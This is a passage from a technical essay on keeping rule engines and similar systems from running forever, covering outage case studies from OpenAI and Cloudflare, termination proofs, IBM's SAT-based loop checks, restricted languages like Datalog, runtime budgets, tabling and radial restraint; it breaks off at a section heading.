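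The usual protection is to set some capacity aside. In the Kubernetes manual's example, a machine with 16 processors and 32 gigabytes of memory leaves 14.5 processors and 28.5 gigabytes for ordinary programs and keeps the rest for system services and a safety margin. The manual advises caution about also capping system services at their reserved share, because a cap set too low can starve or kill those services.

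Reserving capacity on each machine doesn't help if the machines run out of something they all share. On 11 December 2024 OpenAI installed a new monitoring service on its Kubernetes clusters, groups of machines managed together. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* says that the service made every machine send requests to its cluster's control plane, the part that engineers use to manage the cluster. Each request took a lot of computation, and more in larger clusters. Thousands of machines sent these requests at once and overwhelmed the control planes of most of the large clusters.

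Before the launch, OpenAI checked how much processor time and memory the service would use, but not how much load it would put on the control plane. A test on a smaller cluster showed no problems. Cached network addresses also kept other services working for a while, which hid the damage as the rollout continued.

Engineers identified the cause at 3:16 pm, the same minute customers began to notice problems. They needed to remove the service, but could only do that through the control plane, which they couldn't reach. They shrank the clusters, blocked network access to the control plane to stop new resource-heavy requests, and added servers to handle the requests already waiting. The first cluster recovered at 4:36 pm and the last at 7:38 pm.

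### The Cloudflare outage of July 2019

Cloudflare's servers sit between websites and their visitors, passing requests along and blocking attacks. On 2 July 2019, one new firewall rule used up the capacity of the processors that handled web traffic across its whole network, and visitors to its customers' sites got error pages. *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019) is the company's own account.

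The rule was meant to detect attackers slipping their own code into web pages. It did so with a regular expression, a pattern that describes what a piece of text should look like. The part that caused the trouble boils down to `.*.*=.*`. Each `.*` stands for any run of characters, including none, so the pattern means "anything, then anything, then an equals sign, then anything". Matching it against the three characters `x=x` works like this:

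1. The first "anything" takes all three characters and the second takes none. Nothing is left to match the equals sign, so the attempt fails.
2. The engine backs up. The first "anything" now takes `x=`, and the second takes the last `x` and then nothing. Both attempts fail, because the first has already used the equals sign.
3. The first takes only `x`. The second takes `=x` and then `=`, and both attempts fail because the second has used the equals sign.
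4. The second takes nothing. The equals sign now matches, and the final "anything" takes the last `x`.

This retrying is called backtracking, and here it takes 23 steps. With 20 x's after the equals sign, it takes 555. Text without an equals sign takes even more, because the engine has to try every possibility before it can report that there is no match. For 20 x's alone, it takes 4,067 steps. Each of these searches ends, but requests kept arriving faster than the processors could finish the work.

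While reworking the firewall some weeks earlier to reduce its processor use, Cloudflare engineers had mistakenly removed a protection against regular expressions that used too much processor time. The automatic tests checked that the rules blocked attacks and let ordinary requests through, but they did not look for excessive processor use. The new rule did not make the tests run noticeably longer.

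Cloudflare released most of its software in stages, first to its own staff, then to some customers and finally to everyone. Firewall rules skipped those stages so that the company could respond quickly to new attacks, and a change usually reached all its machines worldwide within seconds. The new rule was in a trial mode that would not block anyone, but the engine still ran it on real traffic.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Minutes since release |
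|---|---|---|
| 13:42 | The new rule goes out worldwide | 0 |
| 13:45 | The first alert reaches engineers | 3 |
| 14:00 | Engineers identify the firewall as the cause | 18 |
| 14:02 | They propose switching it off everywhere | 20 |
| 14:07 | A team member switches it off | 25 |
| 14:09 | Traffic and processor use return to normal | 27 |
| 14:52 | The firewall is back on worldwide | 70 |

Finding the cause took longest, partly because the team at first suspected a new kind of attack. Cloudflare had a kill switch, called a global terminate, that could disable one component across the whole network. But the engineers logged in to their internal control panel through one of Cloudflare's own products, which was down. Some had also lost access because a security feature cancelled it for people who rarely used the panel. They had to use a bypass that few of them had practised, which is why five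 minutes passed between proposing the kill switch and using it.

Undoing the change the normal way would have been slower because it required building the whole firewall software twice. But the kill switch left customers without that firewall's protection for 45 minutes, although Cloudflare's other defences kept working.

Cloudflare restored the lost protection, checked all 3,868 of its managed firewall rules by hand and decided to release ordinary rule changes in stages. It also planned to move to a regular expression engine with a guaranteed limit on running time. Ken Thompson had published a suitable method in 1968. An engine using it tracks all the possible positions in the pattern at once, instead of trying one possibility and backing up, so it reads each character of the text only once. It does about twice the work for text twice as long.

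That repair did not remove the danger of sending changes everywhere at once. According to Cloudflare, a firewall change on 5 December 2025 again spread to the whole network within seconds and caused errors, this time through a bug in the older rules software. In 2026 Cloudflare finished a programme of safer configuration changes and revised procedures for emergency access.

### Why attackers can exploit the cost

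An attacker who knows that a system uses such a pattern can deliberately cause the kind of overload that Cloudflare suffered by accident in July 2019. To reject text with no equals sign, a backtracking engine has to try every way of placing the two "anything" parts side by side in it. There are 1,771 ways for 20 characters and about 168 million for 1,000 characters, which take almost no effort to send.

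Rule engines have the same weakness if outsiders can add facts. In the bank's example, 1,000 payments spread evenly over many accounts gave the engine 8,000 combinations to check. If someone instead makes 1,000 tiny payments between two accounts, 500 in each direction, any payment can come first and 500 payments fit each of the next three places. That makes about 125 billion combinations. The index no longer helps, because nearly every payment it finds fits the rule.

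Limiting the number of payments would not prevent this, since both sets contain 1,000. The bank could rewrite the rule to look for circles of accounts instead of circles of payments, so that the two accounts would count only once. Otherwise it needs a time limit on matching, after which the engine stops trying to match the rule.

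## Proving before use that a rule set stops

A termination proof shows, before a system goes live, that no run of its rule set will last forever, whatever facts arrive and whichever match the engine picks first. A time limit, by contrast, ends a run that has already gone on too long. Many rule sets can be proved to terminate, but because of the halting problem, each known proof technique covers only some rule sets.

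### A number that has to run out

The basic technique is to find a number, calculated from the stored facts, that is always whole, is never negative, and falls with every firing. If it starts at 12, the engine can fire at most 12 times. The number has to be whole because a fraction could keep halving without ever reaching zero.

Suppose a warehouse uses two rules:

- Split rule: if a parcel contains more than one item, replace it with two smaller, unlabelled parcels that share its items.
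- Label rule: if a parcel has no label, print one.

An order arrives as one labelled parcel of five items. Each split adds a parcel to the store and creates more work for the label rule. The number of parcels without labels goes up and down, so it isn't obvious that the engine will stop.

The number of splits still needed, S, falls by one with each split. A parcel of five needs four splits, however the engine divides it. If the engine first splits it into parcels of two and three, those need one and two more, or three in total. Printing a label leaves S unchanged, so S alone doesn't prove that the engine stops. Printing a label lowers the number of unlabelled parcels, U, by one, but a split can raise U by two.

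The combination 3 × S + U works. A split lowers 3 × S by 3 and raises U by at most 2, so the total falls by at least 1. A label lowers the total by exactly 1. The order starts at 3 × 4 + 0 = 12, so the engine stops within 12 firings. It uses all 12 if it labels every new parcel straight away, because it then prints eight labels, three of them for parcels that it later splits. If it makes the four splits first, it needs only five labels and stops after nine firings. The proof covers both cases because it doesn't depend on the order in which the rules fire.

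Software can find the weight 3 by writing the total as p × S + q × U and working out what each rule requires. The split rule requires p to be at least 2q + 1, and the label rule requires q to be at least 1, so the smallest whole numbers that fit are p = 3 and q = 1. Automatic provers pass much larger sets of such conditions to a solver. If the solver finds no suitable weights, that doesn't prove the rules run forever, because they may still stop for a reason that no weighted sum can capture.

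The starting value of the falling number matters as much as its existence. In the 64-digit counter, the amount left to count falls with every firing, but it starts far too high for the proof to be useful.

### IBM's mainframe rules

A number that keeps falling as the rules run is hard to find when dozens of rules set and reset the same variable. The alternative is to list the ways the engine could loop and show that each is impossible. Sinz, Lumpp and colleagues (2002) did this for a commercial product that was nearly ready to ship, in *Detection of dynamic execution errors in IBM system automation's rule-based expert system*.

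The product ran companies' mainframes with little help from operators. It started and stopped applications in the right order and moved them to another machine after a failure. An expert system with a few hundred when-then rules made these decisions and could control several thousand applications for one customer. A loop in the rules could have disabled the automation of a whole cluster of mainframes.

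Each rule sets one variable to one value when its condition holds, and the engine skips the rule if the variable already has that value. Sinz and colleagues examined the 41 rules that determine an application's overall status, which has seven possible values.

Take two of those values, a and b. The engine can swing between them if three things are true together: the status is a, the condition for changing it to b holds, and once it is b, the condition for changing it back to a holds. If v is the status, and F_a and F_b are the conditions of the rules that set it to a and to b, the formula is:

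`(v = a) ∧ F_b ∧ F_a[v := b]`

The sign ∧ means "and", and F_a[v := b] means the condition F_a evaluated as if the status were already b. If no set of facts can make the formula true, the engine cannot switch back and forth between a and b.

The heater rules are a small test of this. Let a be "off" and b be "on". The warm rule requires a temperature below 21 degrees when the heater is off, and the save rule requires one above 19 when it is on. Both conditions hold at 20 degrees, so the formula is true there and the loop is real. If the two numbers were swapped, the temperature would have to be below 19 and above 21, which is impossible, so the loop could not occur at any temperature.

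Seven values make 21 pairs, and each pair needs only one check, because swinging from a to b and back is the same loop as swinging from b to a and back. Each formula had 72 yes-or-no variables, with nearly five billion trillion possible combinations, too many to try one at a time. Sinz and colleagues gave the formulas to a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true and rules out a group of combinations when it meets a contradiction. The solver settled every formula in under a second.

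The checks also had to allow for the order in which IBM's engine worked. In their slides on the project, Sinz, Küchlin and Lumpp (2001), in *Verification of the IBM System Automation's Expert System*, give a simplified example with three rules:

- Start rule: if an application is down, should be up, and has everything it depends on, mark it as up.
- Error rule: if an application is up but has an input or output error, mark it as down.
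- Pending rule: if an application has an input or output error, mark the things it depends on as pending.

When an application has such an error, the rules alone would let the start rule and the error rule undo each other forever. This loop never happens if the engine always settles the dependencies before the status, because the pending rule then fires first and the start rule no longer matches. The full check therefore considered only situations in which the engine had already settled everything that comes before the status.

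Even so, the solver flagged seven of the 21 pairs. Most of these alarms required combinations of outside readings that never occur, but the rules did not specify which ones. IBM's experts reviewed the flagged cases and listed the impossible combinations. After Sinz and colleagues excluded these, three flagged pairs remained.

For one of the three loops, the solver listed 301 situations that would start it. Many differed only in variables that neither of the two rules mentioned. After removing those variables, the researchers had a single situation to explain to IBM. An application that should have been available and could be started was running in a degraded state after an external stop had failed, and its overall status alternated between "Degraded" and "Problem". The other two loops reduced to at most three situations each.

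All three loops had survived IBM's normal testing and code reviews. The team reproduced them on a test mainframe, IBM changed the rules before shipment, and a further check confirmed that the final version had no two-step loops among the 41 rules. Sinz and colleagues admit that one could argue these faults were unlikely to surface. But the clusters were supposed to be down for less than 5.3 minutes a year, and a single loop could easily have used up that allowance.

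The check covered only loops of two steps, so it did not prove that the rules always stop. A status could also cycle through three or more values. With seven values, there are 70 possible loops of three steps and 2,344 of three to seven steps. At a second each, checking them all would take about 40 minutes, so the team could probably have ruled out every loop that involves only the status.

Loops that involve several variables are much harder to find. Sinz and colleagues describe one with two variables, in which the rules switch the first on, then the second on, then the first off, then the second off, and start again. A check for two-step loops would miss it. They also note that a set of rules can work as a counter whose only loop passes through every possible state. With 20 yes-or-no variables, that loop has more than a million steps, so checking for loops of one length after another is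 impractical in the worst case.

The study also covered only 41 of the few hundred rules in the rule base. It assumed that outside readings stay fixed while the engine runs, so it could not detect a loop that passes through the outside world, like the one between the air conditioner and the heater.

### Which rules can trigger which

A broader test covers loops of any length, because it depends only on which rules can trigger which. Baralis and Widom applied it to rules stored in databases in *An Algebraic Approach to Rule Analysis in Expert Database Systems* (1994). They draw a point for each rule, and an arrow from one rule to another if firing the first can give the second a new match. If no path along the arrows returns to its starting point, every chain of firings ends and the engine stops. In the sprinkler example, the only arrow runs from the sprinkler rule to the pump rule, so that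 engine must stop.

The test is only as good as its arrows. One of Baralis and Widom's examples has two rules for bank accounts:

- Bad-account rule: if the balance is below 500 and the interest rate is above 0 percent, set the rate to 0.
- Raise-rate rule: if the interest rate is between 1 and 2 percent, raise it to 2.

Both rules read and change the interest rate, so an earlier, cruder method drew arrows between them in both directions and reported a possible loop. Baralis and Widom's method works out the result of each firing. The raise-rate rule sets the rate to 2 percent, which can trigger the bad-account rule if the balance is low. The bad-account rule sets the rate to 0, which can't trigger the raise-rate rule because that rule needs a rate between 1 and 2 percent, so there is only one arrow and no loop. For example, the rate on an account with a balance of 300 goes from 1.5 percent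 to 2 percent, then to 0, and stays there.

Later researchers removed more arrows. *Unrolling Cycle to Decide Trigger Termination* describes one method, which combines the conditions of two rules and deletes the arrow between them if no data could satisfy both. A circle that remains shows only that the rules might run forever. The split rule for parcels, for example, has an arrow back to itself because half of a large parcel may need splitting again, but the falling number proves that it stops.

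A warning that a program may not stop is more useful if it comes with a repair. *Termination Analysis of OPS5 Expert Systems* (Tsai and Cheng, 1994) describes a tool for programmers whose systems had to respond within a limited time. The tool represents a program written in OPS5, an older forward-chaining language, as a graph and checks whether the program will finish in bounded time. If the check does not indicate that it will, the tool finds the "culprit" conditions and uses them to add rules that break the loop.

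Adding a rule can also change the system's decisions. In the heater example, an added rule could end the loop at 20 degrees by leaving the heater either on or off. The two original rules don't determine which is better, so someone who knows what the building needs should review the added rule.

A program that is sure to stop may still respond too late. Cheng and Chen (2000), in *Response time analysis of OPS5 production systems*, found four conditions on how rules trigger each other, any of which guarantees that an OPS5 program stops, and gave a method for calculating the maximum number of firings. They also calculated the maximum number of comparisons the engine makes while matching rules to facts, because matching takes about 90 percent of the running time. Counting firings alone would not reveal the problem with the bank's rule about money that travels in a circle, where the engine may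 check billions of combinations before it fires any rule. In related work, Cheng and Tsai (2004), in *A graph-based approach for timing analysis and refinement of OPS5 knowledge-based systems*, added a tool that generates the test data on which a program runs longest, so that engineers can time the worst case before customers use the program.

### Rules that create new objects

IBM's status had seven values, and the rules could not produce an eighth. Rules that create objects have no such limit. No program can decide in every case whether such rules will stop, because they can simulate any computer. One object represents each cell of the computer's memory at each step, and the rules create the next step's cells from the current ones. The engine runs out of matches exactly when the simulated computer stops, so a program that could always predict whether the rules stop would also solve the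 halting problem.

Database researchers have instead developed tests that are safe but incomplete. A rule set that passes is certain to stop, but one that fails may or may not. A widely used test, weak acyclicity, tracks where new objects can end up. *Revisiting Chase Termination for Existential Rules and their Extension to Nonmonotonic Negation* defines it. The rule that every person has a parent who is a person shows how the test works. This rule uses two kinds of fact, "X is a person" and "X has parent Y", which together have three slots that an object can fill: person, child and parent.

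1. Draw a plain arrow from each slot in the rule's condition to every slot into which the rule copies the same object. The rule copies X from the person slot to the child slot, so a plain arrow runs from person to child.
2. Draw a special arrow from each slot in the condition to every slot into which the rule puts a newly created object. The new parent fills the parent slot and is also a person, so special arrows run from person to parent and from person to person.
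3. Look for a circle that contains a special arrow. The arrow from person back to person is one, so the rule fails the test.

With a circle of this kind, a new object in some slot can lead the engine to create another in the same slot, and so on. Without one, the engine can create only a limited number of new objects, whatever data it starts with. The rule "every person has a birth certificate" passes because a special arrow leads from person to certificate and no arrow leads back. Given ten people, the engine creates ten certificates and stops.

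The same paper gives a pair of abstract rules that fail the test although they always stop. We can restate them as "every member has a sponsor" and "a sponsor who has signed the register is a member". They fail because the arrows run from member to sponsor and back, and the first arrow is special. But neither rule adds a signature to the register, so a sponsor the engine creates never becomes a member or needs a sponsor. The pair passes a test that checks whether one rule's conclusion can actually satisfy another's conditions.

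More accurate tests take more computation. Model-faithful acyclicity, a test by Cuenca Grau and colleagues, applies the rules and reports a danger if a rule creates an object descended from one the same rule created earlier. This test always finishes, but in the worst case its running time grows as an exponential of an exponential, so the check for runaway reasoning can itself exhaust the machine. They therefore added a faster version that works on a simplified summary of the objects but raises more false alarms. In their trials on 336 ontologies (formal vocabularies for subjects such as biology, with rules that connect the terms), many passed the faster version, and the full set of conclusions was usually small enough to store.

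All of this becomes harder if the engine looks for an existing object before creating one. This makes more runs stop, but it can also make stopping depend on the order of the rules. Carral, Gerlach and colleagues (2025), in *Restricted Chase Termination*, show this with rules about bicycles:

- Every bicycle has a part that is a wheel.
- Every wheel is part of a bicycle.
- If X has Y as a part, then Y is part of X.
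- If Y is part of X, then X has Y as a part.

The engine starts with one bicycle and creates a wheel for it. If it next concludes that the wheel is part of that bicycle, every rule is satisfied and the run ends. If it instead applies the rule that every wheel is part of a bicycle, it finds no stored fact that the new wheel is part of anything, so it creates a second bicycle, which also needs a wheel. An engine that always creates the next object before connecting it to the last one never stops.

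It would be useful to know whether a rule set stops whatever order its rules are applied in. An earlier paper claimed that a program could at least confirm this whenever it was true, but Carral and colleagues proved that no program can always do so. The obvious method is to follow all possible runs at once and report success when every run has finished. It fails on their counterexample, in which one rule keeps creating new objects until a second rule, which can fire at any time, stops it. Researchers normally assume that an engine is fair, meaning that it never puts off a waiting rule forever, so the second rule must eventually fire and every run ends. But the engine may create any number of objects first, so there is no longest run and the method never finishes.

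If an ordinary program stops, running it long enough will confirm that. Carral and colleagues' result means that no program can reliably confirm that such a rule set always stops, or that it doesn't, however long the program runs. Even a machine that could solve the halting problem could not always settle the question. They trace the extra difficulty to the fairness assumption and propose a replacement that makes the question easier.

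The problem is milder in practice than the theory suggests. Carral and colleagues cite experiments in which safe tests for stopping and for not stopping determined whether a large share of real rule sets stop. An engine's author can also fix the order in which rules are applied, for example by making the engine draw every conclusion that needs no new object before it creates one. With that order, the bicycle example stops after one wheel.

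### Languages in which every program stops

Instead of testing each rule set, developers can write the rules in a language that cannot express an endless one. The classic example is Datalog, a rule language for databases. It allows recursion, so a rule about who outranks whom can refer to itself, but its rules cannot create objects or build new names from old ones. The number of possible conclusions is therefore limited from the start, as with the 25 pairs in McKay and Shapiro's example, and an engine that stores each conclusion only once must eventually run out of new ones and stop. Such an engine stops even on the badly ordered chain rule that sent a backward-chaining engine into an endless loop.

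The restriction that guarantees Datalog programs stop also prevents them from defining the counting numbers or stating that every person has a parent. Cuenca Grau and colleagues describe the same tradeoff in OWL 2 RL, a restricted form of a standard language for ontologies. It leaves out rules that create objects, so an engine always finishes but misses some correct answers. For example, if every person has a parent and the only recorded fact is that Ana is a person, an engine without the parent rule cannot conclude that Ana has a parent.

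Linux makes a similar trade-off for eBPF, a facility for loading small programs into the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an endless loop could freeze the whole machine. Before a program runs, a checker called the verifier follows the paths through it. Early versions rejected any program that contained a loop. Since 2019 the verifier has accepted loops it can follow to the end, but it rejects a program if it has not finished checking it after processing a million instructions. Some rejected programs would have finished, and programmers have to simplify them or split them up. Inconveniencing one programmer is reasonable when an endless loop could stop everyone's work on the machine.

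A language can also stay unrestricted and leave the decision to the programmer. The compiler for Mercury, a logic programming language, has an optional termination check, described in *The termination analyser based on linear inequality constraints*. It can warn about some definitions that it cannot prove will end. According to the manual, the analysis becomes much more accurate if the compiler can also use information from the program's other modules. The same is true of rule sets, because the rules that together form a loop often have separate authors.

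### False alarms and later edits

Most of the IBM alarms were false, and that could have ended the project. Sinz and colleagues write that nobody in industry has time to sift through large numbers of false alarms. They removed the false alarms by adding the experts' list of impossible combinations to the check.

That list then became part of the proof. If a faulty sensor or a new kind of equipment reports a combination that the experts had excluded, the engine can enter a loop that the check had ruled out. A simple precaution is to keep the list with the running system and raise an alert when the data contradict it.

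Missed faults also do damage, and Sinz and colleagues warn that they can seriously undermine the credibility of formal methods. To avoid missing any, the broad tests, the arrow test and weak acyclicity, pass a rule set only if it is certain to stop, so they can raise false alarms. The IBM check was much more precise about the loops it covered, but it could pass a rule set that contained a longer loop.

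A proof that a rule set stops covers only the rules in the set at the time. Suppose the warehouse later adds a sensible rule that saves postage by combining two parcels going to the same address. Each combination raises the number of splits still needed by one, so that number no longer falls at every step. The engine then splits and recombines the same order endlessly.

Deleting a rule can be just as dangerous. In the slides' example, the pending rule keeps the start rule and the error rule from undoing each other. Someone tidying up the rule base could bring the loop back by removing the pending rule, perhaps because it seems to affect only dependencies.

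IBM's customers could edit some of the conditions themselves, so Sinz and colleagues concluded that checking would have to move from product development to each customer's administrative work. This requires proofs that are easy to use or fully automatic. Each of the 21 checks took less than a second, so speed was not an obstacle. Rerunning all of them after any change would also be safer than picking out the pairs that seem relevant, because the outcome for one pair can depend on rules about other variables that the engine settles first.

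A proof also assumes that the engine works in a particular way. The Red Hat upgrade that made two unchanged rules loop had, in effect, let a rule trigger one it could not trigger before. An engine upgrade therefore calls for a new check, even if the rules have not changed.

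## Limits enforced while the system runs

The proof for IBM's rules covered only two-step loops, and a customer's next edit could invalidate it. A live system therefore also needs a budget, which is a fixed allowance of steps, time, memory or money. The run stops when the budget is used up. A budget works on any rule set, including one that nobody can prove will end. But it can stop a run that was about to finish, and the system must then return something in place of the missing answer. The cut-off is the moment when a budget ends a run, together with the answer the system then gives.

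### What each limit measures and misses

RPX's *Method and apparatus for detecting an endless loop*, an entry in a patent database, describes a simple limit for expert systems. The program counts how often each rule fires and interrupts the engine if any count exceeds a preset maximum. With a maximum of 100, the heater loop ends at the 201st firing, when the warm rule fires for the 101st time. The counts also make the loop easier to fix, because the rules in it have the highest counts.

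A high firing count can result from either a loop or a large job. A warehouse system that labels 5,000 parcels fires its label rule 5,000 times. The count also doesn't show when an engine is busy matching without firing any rules, which can happen with the bank's engine.

Corticon limits how many times a loop can repeat. According to Progress' *How to terminate infinite loops*, the default limit is 100, and the engine ends the loop with an error message on the 101st repetition.

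A step limit caps the total number of rule firings or inferences in a run. Its results are easy to reproduce, since the same engine with the same rules and facts stops at the same point on a fast machine or a slow one. But some steps take much longer than others, so a million steps could take a second or a day. Backward-chaining engines often use a depth limit, which restricts how many rules the engine can chain together in one line of reasoning. This stops Louis's version of the chain rule, which goes one level deeper each round. It doesn't limit the total work, because there can still be far too many lines of reasoning within the permitted depth.

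A clock timeout catches slow matching as well as endless firing, but the same question may get an answer on a quiet machine and none on a busy one. When one program waits for another, their timeouts also have to be compatible. For example, SUSE's *policy evaluation timeout* describes a server that checks requests against policies and allows three seconds for each evaluation, while the Kubernetes program waiting for the result has its own timeout. If the waiting program times out first, the server keeps working on an answer that will not be used.

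A memory cap ends runs that keep storing new facts, such as those caused by the parent rule, which creates a new person each time it fires. The heater loop can run forever under a memory cap because it never stores more than two facts. *System limits*, from an older SWI-Prolog manual, describes separate caps for different areas of memory, which users can change while the program runs. An engine that enforces its own cap can report which area filled up. If the operating system kills the engine, the operator may learn only that it ran out of memory.

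Metered execution assigns each operation a number of units and stops the run when the total reaches a limit. Ethereum, a public blockchain, meters every instruction in the programs its users upload, in units called gas. Adding two numbers uses a few units, and writing a new value to permanent storage uses thousands. Whoever starts a program sets a gas limit and pays for the gas the program uses. An endless loop eventually reaches the limit, and the network then stops the program and undoes its changes but keeps the fee.

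Google (2023) describes two limits that Kubernetes places on the rules engineers write to check changes to a cluster. Kubernetes first estimates how much computation a rule could need, based on the largest sizes that the data may have. A rule usually exceeds this limit only if it does something like comparing every item in a list with every other item, and the list has no maximum length. Kubernetes then measures the actual computation while a rule runs and stops the rule if it exceeds the second limit. In pkg.go.dev's *cel* (2024), the second limit is a million units for each expression, or about a tenth of a second, and ten million overall, or about a second.

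A limit on computation works only if the system counts each operation at a realistic rate. On GitHub, a developer described a test of rules that make permission checks, each of which should have counted as 350,000 units. The 29th check should have exceeded the ten-million-unit limit and stopped the run. The run continued because nobody had connected the list of unit values to this part of Kubernetes, so each check counted as 1 unit, the default.

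All of these limits fail if the engine stops running the code that enforces them. In Drools, for example, if a rule's action contains an endless Java loop, the engine never returns to its firing counter. A watchdog timer avoids this by running outside the program, often in separate hardware. The program has to reset the timer at regular intervals, and if it misses a reset, the watchdog stops or restarts the program.

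The heater loop could still get past a watchdog if the engine resets the timer every time a rule fires. It is safer to reset the timer only after useful progress, such as finishing with one input. Even if the watchdog restarts the system, the cause of the loop remains.

### Tabling

Tabling stores answers and reuses them, much as McKay and Shapiro's system did, and this ends many loops without a budget. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022) traces the idea to methods for analysing the grammar of sentences and credits XSB, a Prolog system described in 1994, with introducing tabled Prolog.

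Kifer and Swift (2026), in *Multi-paradigm Logic Programming in the ErgoAI System*, give an example with three points in a circle, where 1 links to 2, 2 links to 3, and 3 links back to 1. A point is reachable if a link leads to it from the start, or from another reachable point. Asked what is reachable from 1, the engine works as follows:

1. It opens a table for the question.
2. One rule needs the answer to the same question. The table already exists, so the engine leaves this rule waiting for answers.
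3. The other rule finds the link from 1 to 2, and 2 goes into the table.
4. The waiting rule takes 2, follows its link, and adds 3. From 3, it adds 1.
5. From 1, it finds 2 again, which is already in the table. Nothing new remains, so the engine closes the table with the answers 2, 3 and 1.

Ordinary Prolog, trying the rules in the order that Kifer and Swift print them, would loop at step 2 and return nothing.

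*XSB* (2010) explains that tabling guarantees a program will finish if its questions and answers stay below some fixed size. Every program without functions meets this condition, but the rule that generates the counting numbers doesn't, because each answer is larger than the last. Programmers can defeat tabling by accident. If a route finder passes along a list of the places visited so far, returning to a place with a longer list counts as a new question, so the engine doesn't detect the loop. Tabling also doesn't help with the heater, where the rules change the facts themselves.

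A reasoning engine can limit the size of its queries without necessarily losing answers. Given the rule "p(X) if p(f(X))" and the facts p(b) and p(f(c)), an engine searching for everything that is p queries p(f(X)), then p(f(f(X))), and so on, and never returns an answer. ErgoAI, the reasoning system that Kifer and Swift describe, can replace any query above a chosen size with a shorter, more general one. It then returns all three answers, b, c and f(c), and stops.

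### When "not proved in time" becomes "false"

Many rule engines treat a statement as false if they can't prove it. That is reasonable for a complete timetable, where a train that isn't listed doesn't run, but only if the engine has finished its search. Grosof and Swift describe the usual practice in logic programming as setting a timeout or depth limit and treating as false anything the engine has not inferred by then.

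Suppose a building's entry system has three rules:

- List rule: a visitor is barred if their name is on the barred list.
- Sponsor rule: a visitor is barred if their sponsor is barred.
- Door rule: admit anyone not shown to be barred.

Dee's sponsor is Eli, Eli's is Fay, and Fay's is Gus, who is on the list. Dee arrives, and the engine has time for three look-ups:

1. Dee is not on the list, so the engine turns to her sponsor, Eli.
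2. Eli is not on the list, so it turns to Fay.
3. Fay is not on the list. Her sponsor is Gus, but the time is up.
4. The engine has no proof that Dee is barred, so it treats "Dee is barred" as false, and the door rule admits her.

A fourth look-up would have kept her out. The rules and facts are correct, and the mistake comes from the word "not" in the door rule. If rules contain no negation, stopping early only leaves out some true conclusions, but with negation, a missing conclusion can lead to a false one. Anyone who knows about the limit could also cheat by arranging a long enough chain of sponsors.

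One remedy is to reverse the default, so that the system grants access only to people the engine has shown to be cleared. According to *Cedar* (2024), the access-policy language Cedar works this way. It refuses any request that no policy permits, and a policy that forbids a request always overrides one that permits it. The language has no general loops, so every evaluation ends.

Even so, a policy that forbids something can fail to take effect. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that the engine ignores any policy that causes an error during evaluation, for example by referring to a field that doesn't exist. If a policy meant to stop interns from creating task lists contained a misspelled field name, interns could still create them under a general policy that lets everyone do so. Cedar's validator can find such mistakes beforehand, provided that requests have the format it expects.

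Other systems let whoever sets them up choose what happens when a check gets no reply in time. Kubernetes can send each proposed change to an outside program for approval. According to Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control*, the program has 10 seconds to reply by default, and the operator can set any limit from 1 to 30 seconds. If no reply comes, the "Fail" setting rejects the change and the "Ignore" setting lets it through. The default is "Fail", but suppliers can choose "Ignore". Elastic did so for its product, according to *Network policies*, a page from an old version of its manual, so a command that first seemed to time out should succeed after about 30 seconds without being checked.

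Choosing "Fail" isn't always safer, because a breakdown in the approving program can then block every change it is supposed to review, possibly including the repair. The Kubernetes documentation shows how to exempt requests from people with a special emergency permission.

A system can also return a distinct result when it reaches a limit. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers a tool that checks a language model's answers against logical rules. *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results* lists "VALID", "INVALID" and "TOO_COMPLEX" among the tool's possible results, the last being for input that the tool can't process within its time limit. This result helps only if the program that receives it handles it. If a developer blocks only answers marked "INVALID", those marked "TOO_COMPLEX" go through unchecked.

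A forward-chaining engine has a further problem, because a cut-off leaves its facts half changed. In the heater example, the final setting depends on which rule reaches the limit first rather than on what the room needs. The count reaches its limit just after the warm rule switches the heater on, so the heater stays on. If the heater had been on at the start, the save rule would have reached the limit first and the heater would have ended up off.

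### Radial restraint

Grosof and Swift proposed radial restraint, a cut-off that never treats a statement as false just because a proof is missing. It uses a logic in which a statement can be true, false or undefined. Logicians introduced "undefined" for rules such as "Ana is on duty if Ben is not" and "Ben is on duty if Ana is not", which don't determine who is on duty. Radial restraint also uses it for statements too large for the engine to examine.

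The rules for the counting numbers, p(0) and "if p(X) then p(s(X))", show how it works. The engine measures a statement by its depth, the number of levels nested inside each other. The p counts as one level, so p(0) has a depth of 2. Suppose the bound is 4:

1. The engine stores p(0), with a depth of 2, as true.
2. The rule gives p(s(0)), with a depth of 3, and then p(s(s(0))), with a depth of 4. Both are within the bound, so the engine stores them as true.
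3. The rule next gives p(s(s(s(0)))), with a depth of 5. The engine replaces the innermost part with a blank and stores p(s(s(s(X)))) as undefined.
4. The rule applies to this statement too, but after the engine has shortened the result, it is the same statement again. Nothing new remains, and the engine stops.

The system has established that 0, 1 and 2 are numbers, and a single entry covers 3 and everything above it. If asked whether 4 is a number, the system answers "undefined". It gives the same answer if asked whether 4 is *not* a number, so a rule that relies on the negation can't reach a false conclusion.

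Grosof and Swift prove that the method always stops if the bound allows only finitely many statements, as a depth bound does. Any statement it marks true or false has the same value under unlimited reasoning. Raising the bound never reverses an earlier result, but it can settle more cases. With a bound of 5, for example, the method also establishes that 3 is a number. The results don't depend on the machine's speed.

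However, the engine can no longer confirm some true statements, including that 3 is a number when the bound is 4. Anything that depends on an undefined statement is also undefined, unless the engine can prove it another way. In Grosof and Swift's tests, adding the method to XSB increased the running time of programs that don't use it by 0 to 4 percent.

A depth bound keeps the number of statements finite, but that number can grow exponentially as the bound rises, so the engine may need a time limit too. In 2013 Grosof and Swift were still working on how to combine depth bounds with time limits.

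A depth bound also fails to stop runaway arithmetic. A rule that keeps adding 1 to a number never reaches the bound, because 1,000,000 is no more deeply nested than 1. *Understanding Rulelog Computations in Silk* (Andersen, Benyo and colleagues, 2013) solves this with an extra rule that sets the limit directly. In its example, a planner counts its steps and the extra rule applies to any step above 10. The engine returns steps 1 to 10 as true and an eleventh answer, a blank, as undefined.

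Limiting the number of answers is more general. The SWI-Prolog manual distributed by Debian shows a query for the whole numbers from 1 to a million with a limit of three answers. The engine returns three numbers and a blank marked as undefined, with the reason attached so the user can tell that a limit caused it. The manual calls simply dropping an answer that is too large "semantically incorrect".

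The entry system needs a time limit that works in the same way, because its chain of sponsors grows longer without making any statement more deeply nested. ErgoAI can return "undefined" when a question takes too long. Both "Dee is barred" and "Dee is not barred" would then be undefined, so the door rule would no longer conclude that Dee may enter. The program that controls the lock must still keep the door shut when the answer is "undefined".

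### How large a budget should be

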